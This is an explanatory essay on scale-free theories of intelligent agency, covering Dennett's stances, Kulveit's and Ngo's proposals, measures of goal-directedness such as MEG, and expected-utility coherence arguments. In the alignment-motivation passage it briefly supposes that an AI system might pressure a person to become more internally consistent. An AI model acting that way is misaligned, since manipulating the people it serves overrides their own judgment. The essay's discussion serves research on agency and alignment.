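# Scale-free theories of intelligent agency

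## What a scale-free theory of agency is meant to do

A scale-free theory of intelligent agency would use the same kind of mathematical object and the same laws to describe a cell, a person, a company and an AI system. No finished theory of this kind exists. Researchers in neuroscience, developmental biology and AI safety have proposed candidates, some with substantial mathematics and others only sketched, and they disagree about what a finished version would look like.

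Suppose a baker called Maya is saving to open her own shop. A beta cell in her pancreas releases insulin when her blood sugar rises, which helps to bring it down again. Her employer, a company with forty bakeries, opens new branches and undercuts a rival chain. People describe all three in much the same way: the cell keeps her blood sugar in range, Maya is trying to save, and the company is trying to grow. Yet their goals are different. No cell in Maya's body is saving for a shop, and perhaps nobody who works for the company personally cares whether it reaches fifty branches. Levin (2023) points out in *Bioelectric networks* that a person consists of a huge number of cells but has preferences and memories that belong to the person and not to the cells.

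The likeness between companies and bodies may be only a metaphor. If it is more than that, a result about how a company can direct its staff without seriously harming them should have a counterpart about how a body directs its cells, and one proof would cover both.

### Beliefs, goals and surprise

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour we can usefully describe as using beliefs to pursue goals. We usually write a *belief* as a probability distribution, which is a list of possibilities with a probability for each, adding up to one. For example, head office thinks next Saturday will be busy with probability 3/4, while Maya, who has noticed the roadworks outside, puts the probability at 1/2.

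A *goal* is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. Since agents usually care about several outcomes to different degrees, decision theorists represent goals with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Suppose that a large batch of bread has utility 10 on a busy Saturday and −6 on a slow one, when most of it is thrown away, and that a small batch has utility 4 either way. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. For head office, the large batch has an expected utility of ¾ × 10 + ¼ × (−6) = 6, which is higher than the small batch's 4. For Maya, it has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2, which is lower. They share a utility function but disagree about what to bake, because the large batch is better only if the probability of a busy Saturday is above 62.5%, and only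 head office believes it is. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an *expected utility maximizer*.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent might observe. "Bake the large batch unless the road is closed" is a policy.

Several of the candidate theories also need a way to measure how good a belief is and how far apart two beliefs are. The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Suppose three in four Saturdays are busy. Forecasters who give the same probability of a busy Saturday every week then score as follows, in bits (using base-2 logarithms).

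| Probability given to "busy" | Score if busy | Score if slow | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Maya) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 75% (head office) | −0.42 | −2 | −0.81 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.94 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true frequency, whatever it is. So a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to report a higher or lower number.

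Even the best forecaster in the table averages −0.81, because Saturdays really are uncertain. Drop the minus sign and that figure is the *entropy* of the distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average surprise left over for someone who knows the right probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. Maya's average is worse than the best available by 0.19 bits, and this gap is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the true distribution p to her forecast q:

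D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The gap is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It depends on which distribution supplies the outcomes, so it is not quite a distance. If Saturdays were really fifty-fifty and Maya had said 75%, the gap would be 0.21 bits. It becomes infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, as the last row of the table shows.

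### Two senses of scale

The "scale" in "scale-free" refers to *level of composition*, which is where a system stands in a nesting of parts and wholes, such as cell, organism, company and country. When people in AI talk about scaling up a model, they instead have *capability* in mind, which is how well a system achieves goals over a range of tasks.

A higher-level agent can be less capable than its members, although companies do things that no employee could do alone. In the comments on Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether everything comes down to the agents at the top of the hierarchy. Kulveit answered that "top" has nothing to do with power, and gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society. It has a little agency of its own and might book a room or look for new members, but any one of the clever people in it can probably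 plan further ahead than the society can.

A chess engine is the opposite case. Modern engines beat every human player, and there is little to gain from looking for smaller agents inside them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) lists the parts a designer would find in a chess program: strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or in finer detail multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Saying that a consequence-tester has the goal of testing consequences predicts nothing that the program's design doesn't already predict. The engine is far more capable than the Tea Appreciation Society and has one fewer layer of agents. So laws relating parts to wholes can't assume that the whole is more capable than its parts.

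### Dennett's three stances

To explain why the engine is an agent and the transistor is a component, most people working on scale-free theories draw on the same paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which describes three ways of predicting what a system will do.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but for a chess computer it would mean tracing the input energies through the whole machine until it prints a move, which is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job, predicting, for example, that a typewriter's bell will ring when the carriage nears the margin. Someone taking the *intentional stance* ascribes information and goals to the system, assumes that it is rational, and works out the best thing for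 it to do. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

A design-stance prediction goes wrong when something breaks. An intentional prediction can also go wrong when nothing has broken but the design is poor, as with a program that plays endgames badly. Still, the intentional stance is often the only way to predict behavior without much work. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everyone knows which way it will go without studying mice in mazes.

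Dennett regarded doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs as misplaced. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer lets someone explain and predict its behaviour. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can take different stances as the machine's opponent, redesigner and repairman without contradiction. This suits a theory of nested agents, because Maya can then be both an agent in her own right and a working part of a company that is also an agent.

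It is also very permissive. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which on this view closes the switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it at 65. Bennett sets a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and saying "it is looking for food" reveals what these episodes have in common, which a purely physiological account wouldn't. A thermostat hardly meets this standard because it has only one trigger and one response. Maya clearly meets it, and the beta cell looks debatable.

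Kulveit's version of the test is based on compression. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview, he told Filan that agents are the systems for which a description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the cat would be very long. Among groups, a corporation passes the test, but a random crowd probably doesn't, because knowledge of individual people and of crowd physics predicts its behavior better. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real composite agent from several agents who happen to be in the same place.

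### What the theory has to deliver

Kulveit calls the subject *hierarchical agency*, by which he means systems where it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents at the same time, a whole (the "superagent") and its subagents. In his post, written as a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, he sets out what a good formalism would need.

Parts and wholes must be the same type of mathematical object. His example of failure is a formalism in which agents vote and the result is a contract. A contract can't vote, so the construction stops after one step. If Maya has beliefs and goals in the theory while her company is only an agreement among forty managers, the theory can't describe the company as a member of a trade association.

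The objects must also represent goals and beliefs, as well as actions. He rejects Cartesian frames, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, because its objects have no goals, though he otherwise admires it. He also wants his own formalism to be expressive enough for real situations. Different levels must be able to hold different beliefs, as head office and Maya do about Saturday. Agents at one level must also be able to have goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal or a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic.

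Cults best show why these demands are hard to meet. Intuitively, a cult is bad because the group gains agency at its members' expense, until they act a bit like robots carrying out its strategy. Utility functions don't capture this loss. The members' utilities have come to match the group's goals and they approve of what they do, so the cult looks harmonious. A well-functioning family may show the same close agreement, but Kulveit suggests that belonging to one gives individuals more power to act. A formalism that doesn't distinguish the two leaves out something important.

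Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, calls a theory scale-free if it applies at many levels of abstraction and stays true when one zooms in on an agent's parts or out to the group it belongs to. This is stricter than Kulveit's requirement that agents at every level have the same type. For example, a theory could describe both Maya and her company with a probability distribution and a utility function, but claim that people maximize expected utility while companies settle for the first acceptable option. That theory would meet Kulveit's requirement but not Ngo's, because its law for people is false for companies.

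The same distinction explains why Ngo has reservations about the word "hierarchical". A theory that describes something as three layers doing three different things is hierarchical without being scale-free. For example, a management handbook might explain that the board sets strategy, managers plan and staff carry out the plan, but its chapter on boards would not help a reader understand staff. Ngo prefers the word "coalitions" because coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions, as a bloc of countries divides into countries and those into provinces. The disagreement with Kulveit is mostly about the label, since Kulveit also calls the theory he wants scale-free.

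Ngo expects such a theory to exist because he sees many similarities between agency in parts of a mind, individuals, companies and civilizations. These similarities are a reason to look for a theory, but they aren't strong evidence that the same laws hold at all these levels, since things can resemble each other for different reasons.

### The analogy with game theory

Kulveit argues for attempting such a theory by making a historical comparison. Before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others described conflict and cooperation mathematically, knowledge about them was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics. Few people would have guessed that "defection" could be a mathematical concept. Kulveit thinks knowledge about how an agent relates to its parts is similarly scattered today across economics, biology and political science, with no common language.

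In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit co-founded at Charles University in Prague, called game theory "horizontal" because it relates agents at the same level, such as one person to another or one firm to another. The group wants a "vertical" game theory that relates a composite agent to its parts. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and of combining preferences, describes how individuals reach a collective decision, but has no easy way to express what the collective wants from the individuals. In models of a market and its traders, influence does run both ways. But Kulveit objected, in the conversation with Filan, that these traders interact only by placing orders, and that the dynamics change once they can make deals outside the market.

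The practical motive is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People are often in conflict with themselves. If part of Maya wants to save and part of her wants a holiday, "aligned with Maya" has more than one meaning, and the Prague group worries that an AI system might find it useful to pressure her to become more consistent. Another worry concerns companies and states that gradually move their thinking from people to machines. Kulveit suspects that companies and states treat people decently partly because they rely on human brains, and compares those that make this shift with states that depend on oil or diamonds and need their citizens less. Filan pointed to Norway and Australia as exceptions. Kulveit replied that the order of events probably matters, and that countries that had decent institutions before the resource wealth may develop differently.

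Readers of the post raised more fundamental doubts. One argued that a composite of agents is a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another warned that in physics the rules can change completely between small and large scales. If the same is true of agents, there is no scale-free theory of agency to find, and a general argument can't settle whether it is true.

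A third objection was that people who study economies or minds use mathematics for parts of the problem and a mixture of tools for the whole. Kulveit replied that, for example, one can train a model to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, or tell it in English to adjust itself so that what it reads is less surprising. The English version depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and he expects that interpretation to drift under heavy training. This seems like a good reason to want equations, but it doesn't show that they can be found, and Kulveit himself calls the search a moonshot.

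### Where the idea came from

The idea of a mind as a crowd of agents goes back at least to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces it to a robot that they and their students built to copy children's block structures with a camera and a mechanical hand. No single method worked well by itself, even for seeing a block. Minsky's *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986) proposes building a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself", whereas in the later scale-free programme the parts of an agent are agents in the same sense as the whole. Minsky's parts are about the size of a subroutine. Singh stresses that Minsky did not want a unifying principle and thought it a mistake to study minds as particle physicists study matter.

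The wish for one set of laws came from neuroscience and biology. Karl Friston and others developed active inference, the theory that agents perceive and act to make their observations and predictions match. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues argued that many systems, each with a statistical boundary between inside and outside, can assemble into a larger system with its own boundary. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* extends this nesting from cells and organs to organisations and nations. The biologist Michael Levin supplied the term "scale-free". In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he called his hypothesis "Scale-Free Cognition" and defined an individual by the goals it can pursue.

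Kulveit's post followed in November 2024. In March 2025 Ngo published his own proposal, coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a set of subagents that compete and cooperate under agreed decision procedures. He called it a rough sketch, parts of which might not make sense yet, and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

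## When does a system count as pursuing a goal?

If an agent is a system that we can usefully predict by ascribing goals to it, we should be able to measure how much those goals improve our predictions. An observer predicts the system's behaviour once using the goal and once without it, then compares the accuracy of the two predictions. This procedure doesn't depend on whether the system's parts are neurons or employees, so it should work as well on a beta cell as on Maya, her company or a chess program. *Goal-directedness*, the degree to which a goal explains what a system does, would then mean the same thing at every level of composition.

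The argument depends on Dennett's premise that better prediction is enough to justify ascribing a goal. It also depends on the premise that an observer can compute the improvement in prediction from behaviour alone. Writing out the calculation reveals a problem with this second premise.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts with a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is at the left end or the right end, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it.

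What would a mouse that wants cheese do? That depends on how competent it is, so the calculation has to allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

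π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′])

where E[U | d] is the expected utility of option d given what the mouse has seen, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best option.

The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the mouse's actual policy π is the advantage that the best-fitting of these policies has over blind guessing among n options:

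MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ log π_β(d) − log (1/n) ]

Here E_π is the average over what the mouse really does. If it makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, because exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(−ln 2) = ½, and 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. This policy's average logarithmic score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (a bit is 0.69 nats).

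| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50%, at random | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for pursuing it. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. This is an advantage over fixing β at 1, which would make the same mouse seem to want the cheese more if someone wrote the cheese's utility as 2 instead of 1.

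But the formula contains E[U | d], the result the mouse would get from each option, including options it never takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore accept that they can't compute MEG from observations alone, and their algorithms have to run other policies in the same environment. This is easy with a simulated mouse, but nobody can rerun last year with different prices at Maya's company. An observer would need an economic model of the bread market, and the accuracy of the company's score would depend on the accuracy of that model.

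### Reliable failure and longer menus

In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. This follows from the definition, because the location of the cheese predicts both mice's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. But by the same measure, an employee who sabotages every order would look as directed towards the company's profit as a loyal one. They mention that a simple repair is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random, which would put the saboteur below zero. This version seems best for judging whose side somebody is on.

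Scores are also hard to compare between systems with different numbers of options. The maximum for one decision is ln n, which is 0.69 for two options and 2.30 for ten. Suppose a system with ten options picks the one that achieves its goal 60% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. It scores 0.75, more than the mouse that never misses. Dividing each score by its maximum would give the mouse 100% and the other system 33%, but the result would no longer measure an amount of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the evidence reading, in which a larger problem offers more chances to see that success isn't due to chance. A company makes thousands of decisions with many options each, while a beta cell arguably has very few options, so a scale-free theory can't treat the company's higher score as showing that it is more of an agent.

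### Searching for an unknown goal

Often the observer doesn't know which goal to test, but they can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The class needs limits, because the goal of doing exactly what the system did fits any predictable behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore restrict the goals to chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as positions in a maze.

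They also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. For example, if the company's decisions affect next year's profit only through the number of branches it opens, it must score at least as high for branches as for profit. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before next year. However, the score can't show whether the company wants branches for their own sake.

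The experiments used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the edge. In one experiment the researchers added more and more random moves to a good policy. With 10% random moves it scored 2.4 nats for the true goal, with 50% it scored 0.20, and with 90% almost nothing. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

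In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then to 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. The researchers explain the overall fall by saying that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best goal found by the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and "reach those squares" predicts its behavior better than the official goal does. With a single goal square, the search averaged only 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8 and was presumably among the candidates, so the search missed the best answer even in a world of forty squares. The researchers warn that the search only provides a lower bound, and they expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments.

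### Agents versus devices

MEG compares a goal with blind guessing, but many systems that nobody would call agents are easy to predict. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a tougher rival. Their observer considers two kinds of explanation, a *device* that follows a rule from inputs to outputs and an *agent* that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. It starts with equal confidence in both and updates with Bayes' rule:

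P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is the same average over all the candidate rules. In the test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows hundreds of trillions of rules. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the two averages, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

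| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

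The observer attributes the clumsy path to an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple reactions. It attributes the random path to a device with 92% probability, although neither explanation fits that path well. These classifications depend on what the observer assumes about agents. For the path with two balloons, the agent explanation scores 30.3 if the observer assumes that agents sometimes change their minds. If the observer assumes that goals never change, the score rises to 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device.

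### What would the system do if the world changed?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to prices will change its prices. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug could, but it would sit in the same place if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that an observer who considers only actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent.

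Their method identifies agents by experiment. A mouse stands on ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time, and slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. Choosing to go right gets it the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will switch. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

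Kenton and colleagues prove that, with enough experiments of this kind, an algorithm can recover which variables are decisions, which are goals and which agent each belongs to. The proof assumes that every agent learns of each change and responds optimally, which is a strong assumption for an agent like Maya.

Two of their examples are directly relevant to composite agents. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in machine learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. When the model includes all the variables, the algorithm identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. With fewer variables, it identifies a single agent whose goal is reward. Both descriptions are correct at their own level of detail. The other example is a person and a robot that share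 one utility function. The algorithm wrongly merges them into a single agent because it tells agents apart by their goals. It would presumably also merge the members of a cult or a harmonious family.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm needs someone to first label some variables as "mechanisms", the settings that determine how the others behave. It finds no agent when the same mouse is described without these labels. They also think a degree of goal-directedness suits Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that MEG has a corresponding weakness, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in familiar conditions, and the prediction may fail in new ones. An experiment that changes the mouse's environment could distinguish its real goal from one that merely coincided with it.

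### A thermostat and a resting rock

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If it does each equally often, it scores 0.69 nats per decision for the goal of a comfortable room, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues instead consider it a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the target". They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead, which is also purely reactive. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

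For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether its design process is counted as part of the system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most programs that learn by trial and error. They consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns. By this reasoning, a beta cell might be an agent only together with the evolution that shaped it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count cells as agents in their own right.

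Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether someone can read a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and its outputs as good decisions given those beliefs. They don't consider how the machine was created. One odd consequence is that even for a machine with no outputs, which can't affect anything outside itself, an interpretation in which its internal states influence the hidden world can be consistent.

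Whether a rock counts as pursuing the goal of lying still can depend on which options and goals an observer lists. If the rock's only option is to lie there, its MEG is ln 1 = 0. If the observer adds "roll away" as a second option, the rock always stays and its MEG rises to ln 2, or about 0.69. Orseau and colleagues' formulas are just as sensitive to the list of goals. Suppose we add a fifth action to their grid, staying put, and the rock takes it 25 times in a row. With the four balloons as the only possible goals, the formulas give a near-certain probability that the rock is a device. If we add "stay where you are" as a goal, the probability that it is an agent jumps to 99%, because the simple device model in their experiments spreads its probability over every possible way of reacting, while the agent model has only five goals to choose from. The general version of their theory gives more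 weight to shorter rules, and "always stay" is about as short as a rule can be, so the agent model's advantage should mostly disappear.

The test by intervention does better here. On a slope, the rock would have to brace itself to stay put, and it rolls.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this sort of dependence is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

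Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal depends on how an observer describes it. The observer may or may not include a stick within the boundary of the person holding it, and whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables are in the model. Someone could describe a broken thermostat that always heats to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, or a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with all behaviour, so an observer needs some extra principle, such as simplicity, to pick out meaningful goals. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

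Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame. The examples are convincing, and Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. But Abel and colleagues go further by calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, yet police can still measure whether a car is speeding. Two frames can both be possible when only one is useful for prediction, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames.

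Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any objective measure exists. Some of their cases seem less damaging than they suggest. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks just like searching for cheese. The same happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MEG is zero in both cases, provided the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. Zero seems right if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse could do there would show what it wants.

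Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Goals that lead to the same actions in the maze get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them by changing the maze, but each goal can always be split further, so no finite set of experiments settles exactly what the mouse wants. Experiments might still settle enough for a particular purpose, such as setting a mousetrap, which doesn't require knowing what kind of cheese the mouse prefers.

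They also consider two mice racing for the same cheese. If one mouse turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other decides, but the models behind MEG have only one decision-maker. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical problem for anyone measuring a single mouse, and a more serious one for a scale-free theory, because a composite agent always contains several decision-makers.

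Looking for goals inside the system might be better. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different networks can serve the same goal. But the classifiers were given only the raw weights of networks trained on simple artificial tasks, so the result is weak evidence about methods that examine a network's workings in more detail.

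They accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. An observer who fixes the variables, options and candidate goals can compare two programs on the same task, or the same company before and after a change of management. The observer can also check whether "grow" predicts the company's decisions better than "please the founder". But the observer can't rank the beta cell against the company, because the two don't share variables or options.

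The same formula can still apply to parts and wholes. Suppose two of the company's bakeries each discount either rye or white bread every morning, and they never choose the same bread. Each bakery's choice looks like a coin toss on its own and scores 0. If the pair is treated as one system, only two of the four possible combinations ever occur, and the goal of offering different discounts scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. So the scores of the parts don't determine the score of the whole. MEG has no law that connects them, and a theory that meets Ngo's standard would need one.

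### When a set of agents has an intent of its own

A reviewer of Kulveit's post on hierarchical agency proposed a toy model in which every member of a group can have an intent while the group has none. In the model, a known process, which may involve randomness, turns an agent's decision and the state of the world into an outcome. The agent has an intent if some belief and utility function make its actual decision strictly better than every alternative. The belief may depend on the decision, as in "if I do this, the world is probably like that".

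The same definition applies to groups, with an individual counting as a group of one. The members' decisions count as one joint decision, and everyone else's decisions count as part of the world.

The example resembles matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Anna wins if they match and Ben wins if they differ. Each can also toss a fair coin and show the result. Suppose both toss. Anna's toss makes sense if she wants a match and believes that Ben will show the opposite of any fixed choice she makes. Either fixed choice would then always lose, while tossing wins half the time. Tossing is her single best option, so she has an intent. Ben also has an intent if he wants a mismatch and believes that Anna will copy any fixed choice he makes.

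As a pair, they face no other players and no other uncertainty, so only the utility function matters. Tossing two coins gives each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼, so its expected utility is the average of their four utilities. The pair could instead fix both choices to get the best outcome, whose utility is always at least that average. No utility function therefore makes tossing both coins the single best joint decision, so the pair has no collective intent. If they both show heads, the pair does have collective intent, because giving that outcome utility 1 and the others 0 leaves every other joint decision with an expected utility of at most ½.

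Anna's and Ben's individual intents depend on unusual beliefs. If Anna had a fixed belief about what Ben would show, tossing the coin would give her the average of what she would get from heads and from tails, which can't be better than both, so she would have no intent either. The model is also so lenient that a rock with only one option passes, since that option is trivially its best. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought extending it would first require a better theory of single agents.

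## What capability implies about an agent's structure

To measure goal-directedness, an observer has to choose in advance which options and goals to consider. A proof that every sufficiently capable agent has beliefs and a utility function would make that choice easier, because the observer would already know what form the goals take. It would also give a scale-free theory one of its laws, because if capability alone guarantees this structure, a capable company should have it just as a capable person does.

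### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when expected utility describes someone's preferences. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, which give each outcome a probability. "Keep the job for certain" is a lottery, and so is "open a shop that succeeds with probability 60%". Their theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent considers X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
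- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance p of Y and otherwise Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

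An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. Suppose Maya prefers a successful shop to her job, and her job to a failed shop. We assign the successful shop utility 1 and the failed shop utility 0. At some chance of success, she is just as happy to gamble on the shop as to keep her job. If that chance is 70%, the job has utility 0.7. Independence lets us replace the job with that gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to some overall chance of a successful shop, and Maya prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

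The theorem doesn't show that Maya does any such calculation, or that she or anyone else satisfies the axioms. Some theorists reject the independence axiom, particularly for groups. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a version that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences, though it needs its own axioms.

### Money pumps

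The usual reason for expecting agents to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can be expensive. Suppose Maya prefers premises on the High Street to the Market Square, the Market Square to Station Road, and Station Road to the High Street, and would pay £100 for any of these improvements. She holds a lease on Station Road. A landlord charges her £100 to swap it for one on the Market Square, another £100 to move to the High Street, and a third £100 to return to Station Road. This series of trades, called a *money pump*, leaves her with the lease she started with and £300 less.

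The simple pump works if Maya considers one offer at a time. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance, and that the landlord leaves as soon as she refuses one. She can see that accepting the second offer would lead her to accept the third and end up on Station Road, £300 poorer. She prefers the Market Square, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid £100 for premises she likes better, and her preferences are still circular. The simple pump therefore works more easily on weak planners than on strong ones. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published more careful pumps against violations of all four axioms.

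### The coherence argument

Many people in AI safety have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid *dominated* strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Agents that we can't represent as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
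3. So we can represent sufficiently capable agents as expected utility maximizers.

The premise about capable agents is plausible when losses are frequent and serious. A trading firm, for example, deals every day with people looking for its mistakes. Nobody is trying to exploit a beta cell in this way, and if it would respond inconsistently in a situation that never arises, the inconsistency does it no harm.

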